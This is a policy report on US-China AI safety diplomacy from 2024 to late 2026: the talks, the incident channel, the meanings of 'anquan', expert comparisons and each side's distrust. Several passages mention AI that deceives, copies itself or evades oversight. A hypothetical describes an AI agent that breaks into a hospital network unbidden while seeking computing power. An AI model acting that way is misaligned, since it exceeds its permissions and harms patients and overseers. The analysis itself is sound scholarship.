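# Do US and Chinese perceptions of each other's willingness to cooperate on AI safety reflect real cultural divisions?

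## The question, the argument behind it and the talks so far

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have talked on and off about its dangers since 2024. This report uses "AI safety" broadly to mean efforts to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Both governments say that AI must stay under human control. Xi Jinping said this to Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026). Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

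Yet officials in each capital hear from people around them that the other side is not serious. Some Americans familiar with the first official talks complained that the Chinese delegation had not engaged with the gravest risks. Some Chinese observers think the United States proposes guardrails to constrain others when its technological lead is small. Both views appear in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue, while strategic mistrust between them has grown.

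Are those beliefs about the other side accurate? If not, the cause might be culture, conflicting interests that make it convenient to think poorly of the rival, or a simple mistake.

### Four premises

The hopeful view is that the two governments misjudge each other and could cooperate more if they stopped doing so. The argument for this view has four premises.

- **P1:** Policymakers in each country believe that the other government is uninterested in AI safety, or in cooperating on it.
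- **P2:** That belief understates the other government's interest.
- **P3:** The error comes from exaggerated assumptions about the other country's culture.
- **P4:** Correcting the error would make more cooperation possible.

These are separate claims, and evidence for one often does not support another. Someone can accept P1 and reject P3, the claim about culture, which draws heavily on a 2020 paper by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues. For example, an American official with no opinion about Chinese culture may dismiss Chinese interest in safety because of one disappointing meeting, or because a tough policy is easier to defend if China does not care about safety.

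P3 and P4 both assume that there is an error, so both fail if P2 is false. P4 does not depend on P3, because an error with a simple cause, such as too few meetings, is as worth correcting as one with deeper causes. P4 can also fail even if the other premises hold, since two governments that understand each other perfectly may still prefer to race. Each premise also has to be true of both countries. American officials might underestimate China's willingness to cooperate while Chinese officials judge the United States correctly, in which case half of the argument would fail.

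Suppose a blocked drain between two neighbours, Ana and Ben, floods both their cellars. Ana believes that Ben does not care about the flooding. This is a *second-order belief*, a belief about what someone else believes or wants. Ben may care a great deal and still refuse to pay half of the repair because he would rather buy a pump for his own cellar. In that case he lacks *willingness to cooperate*, which is readiness to accept some loss or limit for a joint gain. Now suppose Ben has paid a builder to survey the drain and has shown Ana the bill. If she still thinks he will never contribute, her belief is a *misperception*, because the evidence available to her does not support it. Her doubt would be reasonable if he had only told her that floods are bad.

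Most of what the two governments have told each other about AI so far is closer to the remark over the fence.

### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The first official talks on AI between the US and China took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs (2024) translated the Chinese government's published summary of the meeting. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council chaired for the US. The talks produced no agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to setting up a table.

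At the Geneva talks, the American delegation concentrated on misuse of AI, including misuse by China, while the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. According to Geopolitechs, some Americans later complained in private that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. The complaint is second-hand and comes from one side, but it bears on P1 because for two years Geneva was the only official AI meeting from which either government could judge the other.

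The chairs' posts partly fit the complaint. For the 2024 talks with the United States, China chose the official who ran relations with that country. For a dialogue with Britain in May 2025, it chose the head of the foreign ministry's arms-control department and brought officials from the ministries and agencies responsible for science, industry and the internet, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry may have taken the technical risks less seriously in 2024, or it may have seen any talks with the Americans as mainly a matter of a strained relationship and chosen its chair accordingly. We can't tell from a chair's job title which explanation is right, or much about the expertise of the rest of the delegation.

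In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons (*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz). The commitment is narrow, but it specifies a type of weapon and a decision, which the 2026 agreements do not.

After Trump returned to office, official contact on AI safety largely stopped. His administration had little enthusiasm for the Geneva format, and dealings on AI centred on chips and computing power. Unofficial contact continued through Track II dialogues, in which scholars, former officials and company staff meet without the power to commit their governments. The eighth round of one such series, held in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Chinese officials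 were meeting British ones on AI that same year, so the lull looks specific to the American relationship rather than a sign of Chinese aversion to the subject.

The subject came up again in the spring of 2026, when a US Treasury official said on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing. Geopolitechs suggests that an important reason was Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic. Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws had alarmed officials, and Chinese developers seemed to be only months behind. The essay presents this explanation as a guess, though an informed one, since its writer takes part in Track II meetings.

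Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with "strategic stability", business confidence and a return visit in the autumn. On AI, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, and spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance. Bessent described a joint defence against third parties, while Guo described a conversation between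 two leading powers about the technology as a whole.

### The Washington terms, September 2026

Trade negotiators prepared the next step. In mid-September Bessent said he was willing to discuss shared AI risks with Chinese officials, according to an Axios report that Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) relayed to Chinese readers. That same week the Chinese foreign ministry warned against spreading panic and rejected calls from American AI companies for slower development, which the Trump administration had already turned down. Both governments were ready to talk but unwilling to slow down, which shows little willingness to cooperate if willingness means giving something up.

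On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end; the rest is about trade. Bessent gave more detail to the broadcaster CNBC. According to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), he said that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

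Xi's three-day visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government issued its own text. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its AI terms, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for Axios, come to two things:

- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November;
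- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same two measures, calling them a "China-US AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents", according to the AFP report *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

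The two sides' accounts match in substance but use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", which Mint reads as neither confirming nor denying Trump's account. The ministry's own text kept "AI". In the technical literature, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, but the Trump administration uses the phrase for AI of every kind. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore a dialogue about AI, and its title is not evidence that the two governments have agreed to discuss machines beyond human ability.

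A more practical gap is that neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for alerting each other, and probably some technical staff to run the line. Specialists at the Brookings Institution gave VOA examples of what might qualify. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on events with severe physical or economic consequences, such as an AI system accidentally setting off a cyberattack that knocks out a hospital. Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks.

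The Chinese list of unresolved issues is much the same. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists tasks for November. They include a shared grading of risks, and rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and what follows if a government fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said there had not been enough time to resolve these matters. Unlike the American list, the commentary also includes placing AI governance in a wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

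### Shenzhen, and the session promised for November

Bessent set out American expectations in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him presenting the dialogue as new work begun at Trump's direction. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he described the incident channel as a way for either government to warn the other promptly. Six days later the channel did not yet work. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters interviews with people briefed on the preparations, who said contact still ran mostly through senior officials directly.

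Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The best-known result became public a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

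The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's text doesn't mention limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to the military point and his ministry may have left it out, or Bessent may have turned a broad remark about human control into a specific one about armed forces. The Chinese government has not confirmed the military version, so Bessent is the only source for it.

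Even if that official's account is accurate, it is unclear what the understanding covers. Bessent referred to "any" military decision and, in the same interview, to "major" military actions and operations. The second wording would exclude many smaller decisions. He also did not explain what human involvement means. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once or confirms every strike. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

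On 20 November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety's sake, as Frudd (2026) reported for the Epoch Times in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous For Major Military Actions’*. Earlier that week, at the APEC summit, he had declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chinese officials could find evidence in that week's speeches both for and against American willingness to cooperate.

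The leaders' meeting touched on AI but was not the separate dialogue session promised for November. Shortly after the summit, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet udn, reported that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade-consultation channels. It counts the September meeting under He and Bessent as the first session, so the numbering has restarted since Geneva. A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), dated 24 November, also places the next dialogue in November, though it may simply repeat the September terms.

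No readout or press report of the AI session scheduled for 27 November has come to light. That is weak evidence that the session was postponed, since a meeting can go unannounced for days. Still, a sister body, the agriculture working group, held its first session in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

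The wider truce has held despite new American limits on chip exports. The Straits Times reported in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that on 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on several critical minerals, and that Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

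## What "AI safety" means in Washington and in Beijing

The two governments have agreed to report AI "incidents" without defining the word, and "AI safety" is no better defined. An official who says that the other side is uninterested in safety could mean any of four things:

- reliable products: an AI system works as its makers promise, so a diagnostic program does not invent a tumour;
- protection from misuse: criminals, terrorists or hostile states cannot use AI to build weapons or break into computers;
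- human control: people can still correct an advanced system or shut it down, even if it deceives or resists them;
- political order: AI does not produce or spread material that threatens the state or the ruling party.

A government can work hard on one of these and neglect another, so the belief in P1 that the other government is uninterested in AI safety can be true under one meaning and false under another.

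### One Chinese word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually suggests accidents and security suggests attackers, so a translator has to choose between the two words.

One example is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a 2024 document from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The Chinese original came with its own English title, which begins "Basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, changed "security" to "safety" in its translation. According to the translator's note, it did so because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

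A foreign reader who saw only the "security" title would expect rules against hackers, and might conclude that Chinese regulators had overlooked the dangers of AI itself. Someone who saw CSET's "safety" title would expect accident prevention, and might be surprised to find guidelines on how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system. The document covers more than 30 risks, including biased algorithms and copyright infringement, and neither "security" nor "safety" describes all of them. It later grew into a national standard. CSET's translation of that standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, keeps "safety" in the title but gives the purpose as improving "safety and security".

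Context often shows whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The official English version translates this as "safety". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argued that this was the right reading because the clause follows passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content is covered in a separate section. The Party therefore seemed to have large threats to the public in mind.

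An older phrase has misled foreign readers into seeing too much concern about runaway AI in Chinese texts, rather than too little. For years Chinese leaders called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". In English this sounds like a worry about machines escaping human control, but Sheehan thinks the leaders meant national security and China's own control over the technology.

All four meanings appear in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which has an official English text. The risks it lists include false chatbot output, help for people who want to build biological weapons, AI that tries to "seize control from humans", and threats to "ideological security". They also include "unilateral coercive measures", such as export restrictions, that cut off supplies of chips and software, so American chip controls count as a risk to AI safety under this classification.

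A second version of the framework followed in September 2025. It added a category for AI's wider effects on society, including job losses and pressure on energy supplies, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. *Anquan* can thus cover more than the four meanings above. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the second version covers weapons and loss of human control in more detail than the first. They also noted that China's binding AI rules have so far focused mainly on political content, whereas the framework is only guidance.

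The Party has its own reason to worry about AI escaping human control, because Sheehan and Singer note that such a system would also escape the Party's control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, combined these concerns in a commentary for China's internet regulator. According to China Daily (2025), he wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

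### The American change of words

American officials used to speak freely of AI safety. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title, and his administration set up an AI Safety Institute to develop tests for advanced models. Donald Trump rescinded the order in 2025. His administration has avoided the word "safety", according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The paper quotes Vice-President JD Vance as saying that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety."

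Later in 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still evaluates models. According to Geopolitechs, it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best American systems. That test measured ability, so it does not show how much of the institute's work on dangers continued after the name change.

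Meanwhile, Chinese institutions were adopting the word "safety", which Washington had dropped. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) described China's new counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In mid-2025, names alone were poor evidence that China cared about AI safety and the United States did not, because adopting a name requires no action and the Chinese body's name also includes "Development".

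By May 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described AI safety as suddenly back on the agenda between the two countries, although the administration had not yet settled on a term for it. Bessent aimed to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which is protection from misuse, though he did not call it that. Still, a Chinese official who remembered Vance's speech had some reason to doubt American interest in AI safety.

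### What the experts and the documents share

Two groups of researchers have compared what people in each country say about particular dangers, rather than what terms they use. Both studies rely essentially on material from 2024, before American terminology changed.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials, leading academics and company experts. To find the Chinese statements, Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), which led them to other search terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" (making an AI system's aims match what people want). Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.

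Several of the same fears appear in both countries. Scientists at Peking University have written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. In the United States, witnesses have warned senators about loss of control. The clearest difference is that Chinese sources also treat forbidden political speech as a danger. China's TC260 requirements for chatbots cover models that can deceive humans or copy themselves, the suspension of users who keep asking for illegal or "unhealthy" information, and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

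This evidence shows that the fears exist in both countries, but not how common they are. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, which excluded sceptics, and they describe their method as subjective. One of their American quotations is testimony by Yoshua Bengio, who teaches in Montreal. The statements also propose different forms of cooperation. The Chinese government wanted an institution within the United Nations framework, while an American bill proposed alliances with "like-minded countries", a phrase that rarely includes China.

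Siddiqui and colleagues were more systematic. In April 2024 they gathered 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and discussed where their judgments differed. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

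| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | unreliable systems; too little information for users | using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
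| Weak | privacy | risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement was strongest on reliable products. Overlap on "dangerous capabilities" was graded "moderate", but that category includes both misuse and human control, and the overlap varied within it. It was quite strong on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On AI that copies itself or evades human oversight, the researchers found some Chinese concern but far more discussion in the United States. They also noted that a Chinese test of AI models listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same broad category as gambling and pornography, while the concern in American documents was whether AI would make it easier to build a weapon.

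The study's lowest grade for agreement was "weak," so it had no way to record a complete lack of agreement on a topic. The closest case was a narrower concern, found in American documents, that data held by the federal government could help someone develop dangerous AI capabilities, for which the researchers found no Chinese equivalent.

None of the eight graded risks covers political order, so although the researchers say that Chinese evaluations concentrate more on politically sensitive content, this difference could not lower any of the grades. The American half of the table is also out of date. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of its 189 passages, many of them from the Biden order that Trump later rescinded. The table is good evidence that Chinese and American institutions described many of the same technical problems in 2024, but much weaker evidence of the US government's current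 priorities.

### Do the companies agree?

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments that closely resembled promises Western developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Both included red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and more openness about what models can do. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) describes this as a "surprising consensus" among leading developers on the need for safeguards.

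Singer also reported that the Seoul promises centred on red lines, meaning levels of danger that a model must not cross, and on what a company would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese commitments lacked this focus and gave more space to protecting data and infrastructure. He suggested that red lines may have seemed too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to strengthen the economy.

In a reply for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, Alex Colville argued that similar wording concealed a different idea of safety. A Chinese standard due to take effect in November 2025 also requires red-teaming, with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that developers must update every month. Violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the standard's list of 31 risks. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the commitments had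 helped to write the standard, so Colville thinks they probably understood "safety" in the commitments the same way.

He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The chatbots from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen suggested some but added official initiatives.

Colville makes a strong case that Chinese developers must protect political order whatever else they do, but this does not show that they ignore other dangers. He accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards, and we cannot infer from a chatbot avoiding questions about Uyghurs whether it has passed a test for help with biological weapons. Singer's evidence, in turn, does not show that companies act on these dangers, since they can copy one another's promises without keeping them.

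The two governments disagree about what safety means more deeply than either side's promises show. Colville notes that some Western writers on AI count authoritarian control of information among the technology's catastrophic risks. On this view, part of what Beijing calls safety is a danger. The two governments could hardly cooperate on political order, but they could still work together to keep AI-designed weapons away from terrorists.

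### Two lists in one room

The same differences come up in Track II talks. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese policymakers and industry figures mostly raise current concerns: American chip restrictions, model registration, forbidden content, copyright and AI companions. American participants mostly raise the most advanced models and the chance that future AI agents will deceive people or escape control. This is one participant's impression, but it fits the pattern in the documents.

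Each side tends to judge the other by its own definition of AI safety. Some Chinese experts point to their country's many AI rules and ask why the United States, which has no general federal AI law, presents itself as the leader on safety. American experts answer that state laws and consumer protection rules already apply to AI, and that existing law was not designed for the dangers that concern them most.

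The Americans complained about the 2024 Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation criticised chip restrictions. Four months later, TC260's framework listed such restrictions as a safety risk, so the Chinese delegates may have thought they were discussing AI safety. They may equally have used the broad word "safety" to raise a trade grievance. Either way, their criticism is weak evidence of whether they cared about human control of AI.

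### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down the operating theatres. Which meaning of "safety" applies depends on the cause. If a criminal gang sent the agent, the problem is misuse. If a company had only asked the agent to find cheap computing power, and it broke in without being told to, the problem is a failure of human control. If the hospital had bought the agent to look for weak points in its network, and a fault made it damage the systems it was testing, the problem is an unreliable product.

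The Chinese government could call all three cases *anquan* matters. TC260's framework covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, faulty systems that threaten people's safety, and future AI that acquires outside resources by itself. But China's practical arrangements may be less complete. Chinese guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention the risks of the most advanced systems only briefly, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

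American officials would probably also take all three cases seriously, though the current administration might call them cybersecurity problems or "SI incidents" rather than "safety" issues. The hospital case is, after all, close to Kyle Chan's example of an event for the incident channel.

Political order would be at issue only if, say, someone used AI to fake pictures of dying patients and spread them online. TC260's framework would count the pictures as a safety risk too, while American officials would be less likely to think they should report them to Beijing. The negotiators could avoid much of this difficulty by describing the events each government must report, such as an AI agent entering a hospital's network without permission, and leaving the word "safety" out of the definition.

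## What each government believes about the other

Suppose the negotiators agree on a list of events to report, and an AI agent then breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. An American official might expect no call from Beijing for any of three reasons. The Chinese government might not care enough about such accidents to look for them. It might investigate thoroughly but tell Washington nothing because it does not want to work with the United States. Or it might promise to report everything and then hide the cases that embarrass it. A Chinese official waiting for news of an accident in Texas could have the same doubts about Washington.

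We can call these beliefs indifference, refusal and cheating. Separate names are useful because different evidence is relevant to each, and people often combine all three as "they aren't serious about safety".

| Belief about the other government | Evidence that would weaken it | Evidence that would leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference: they do not care about the risk | money, staff and rules that it devotes to the danger at home | speeches to foreign audiences |
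| Refusal: they care but will not cooperate with us | concrete offers, and limits it accepts in exchange for ours | safety work at home |
| Cheating: they will promise and then break the promise | promises it has kept; inspections that would expose a breach | new promises |

P1, the premise that each side's policymakers think the other side is uninterested in AI safety or in cooperating on it, covers suspicions of indifference and refusal. Expecting the other side to cheat also means doubting its willingness to cooperate, since a government that plans to cheat is not ready to accept the limits an agreement would impose. A strict Chinese law on AI accidents would give an American who suspects China of indifference good reason to reconsider, but it would not address the concerns of one who expects China to cheat.

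### "China has no guardrails"

Donald Trump expressed American doubts about China in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which CBS broadcast on 8 November (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Douthat asked whether America should accept the risks of AI in order to beat China. Trump said that the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", but that he opposed rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position". He added, "We're leading number one. And China has no guardrails, by the way", as Financial Express quotes him.

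Taken literally, this claim is about Chinese rules, not what Chinese leaders care about, and the record of Chinese regulation can confirm or refute it. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Douthat objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump answered that whatever Xi Jinping says there is law. Trump had made the same point to Fox News in September: "President Xi is the guardrail. I mean, you can do anything in China" (Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*).

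If Xi is the guardrail, how well China controls AI depends on how much he worries about it. Trump told Douthat that Xi was deeply engaged with AI, but he could have meant its promise as easily as its dangers. So the remark is weak evidence that Trump thinks the Chinese government is indifferent. Trump plainly believes, or wants voters to believe, that no law slows Chinese developers and that the US should not pass laws that slow its own.

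Trump has also suggested that China gains when Americans worry about AI. In September he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". He said the critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to succeed, and "that could also be China".

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The accusation concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The advisory named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to the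 South Korean news site OhmyNews (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that the charge had no basis in fact or law and that AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

The agencies accused companies, not the Chinese state, and the accusation was about copying, not safety. Still, an official who accepts it has a reason to expect cheating, and better Chinese safety rules would not remove that reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to combine this distrust with a readiness to talk. He floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies during the summer's argument over distillation (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*), and within weeks he was negotiating the incident channel.

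The administration's main AI strategy, published in July 2025 as "Winning the Race", treats AI throughout as a contest, but *AI's Great Power Paradox*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, counts only three substantive references to China in it. The strategy is therefore less informative about the administration's view of China than its title suggests, because a government can want to outcompete a rival without having any opinion on whether that rival is worried about AI safety.

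Some Americans say that cooperation with China is necessary and possible. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Siddiqui and colleagues, several of them at American universities, looked for common ground that official talks could use. None of these people makes policy, so their views show only that some informed people in the United States disagree with the gloomier view.

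### What Beijing heard in September

Amodei's essay also gave Chinese officials and newspapers a prominent American safety proposal to answer. He wanted companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, but argued that the United States could slow only by as much as its lead over China, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to stop smuggling, distillation and the remote use of data centres abroad. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI"放缓论"倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* reports that he wrote that the American lead could grow considerably within three to five years if governments carried out these measures well.

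The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook". Two days later it accused Amodei of also having a commercial motive, to protect a technological monopoly. The containment charge has some basis, because Amodei did tie the slowdown to measures meant to keep China behind. But his essay was not American policy. Within about two days of the newspaper's first attack, Trump called the campaign for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

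The Chinese foreign ministry was more careful. At its press conference on 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked about the proposed slowdown and the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that AI concerned the common welfare of humanity and that all sides should make it open, inclusive and beneficial. According to Legal Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, he then said that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance.

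The "threat narratives" Guo opposed could be about AI itself or about China. KPBS's English version uses the word "fearmongering", which could lead an American reader to think that Beijing dismisses fears about AI itself. According to Legal Daily, Guo was asked about American companies calling China's AI a threat, so in its account the narratives are about China. Xinhua's headline uses "AI threat narratives", which fits either reading. EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) reported that on the same day Guo also said China would keep working with other countries on cybersecurity risks in the age of AI. A general dismissal of AI's dangers is therefore unlikely.

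Reports that the ministry rejected a slowdown also overstate what it said. In the reported answer, Guo took no position on how fast companies should develop AI. The next day the ministry added that a few countries or companies could not produce an effective solution on their own, and that governance needed "true multilateralism". The ministry was objecting to who was making the proposal, and did not say whether Beijing would accept a slower pace if it had helped set the terms.

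Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article about AI on 13 September. He called for a "security barrier" around AI and closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and military uses. He described AI as a new field of "rivalry between great powers". KPBS reports that a top Chinese security official, apparently Chen in the same article, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. An official can thus take the dangers of AI seriously while regarding the United States as an obstacle.

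Chinese scholars tend to object to the terms on which Americans would cooperate. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lianhe Zaobao that both sides agree that safety is needed but disagree about how to balance it with development and who defines the rules. He granted that security and intellectual property could be legitimate grounds for Amodei's measures, but said that a measure becomes competition policy if it is judged by whether it delays Chinese progress. Sun and Zhu Feida, a computer scientist in Singapore, both thought the cooperation Americans have in mind was lopsided. This comes close to believing that the United States cares about safety but refuses to share control of it.

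Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has written about American policy twice this year, with a shift in emphasis. In May, Xiao complained in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominated many American policy discussions, and that people overlooked China's openness to dialogue. By September, Xiao credited Washington with "a strong interest in discussing shared frontier AI risks" and cited an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security that the Trump administration issued in June.

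The same September article describes mistrust spreading into new areas. The American government restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Each step gives officials on the other side another reason to suspect that "security" only means protection against them.

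Chinese writers sometimes describe the United States as reckless. Beijing Review (2026), a state magazine, warned in May that some Americans wanted to deploy nuclear-capable autonomous systems in the Asia-Pacific region. Chinese experts make a milder form of the same complaint when they point out that the United States has no general federal AI law. These are the nearest Chinese equivalents to "China has no guardrails", but they concern American weapons and legislation, and Xiao's account of the June documents suggests the opposite.

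### Two different complaints

American officials who doubt China mostly complain about its conduct. They say that it places no limits on its developers and that its companies copy American models. Chinese officials and newspapers mostly complain about American motives and about who would write the rules.

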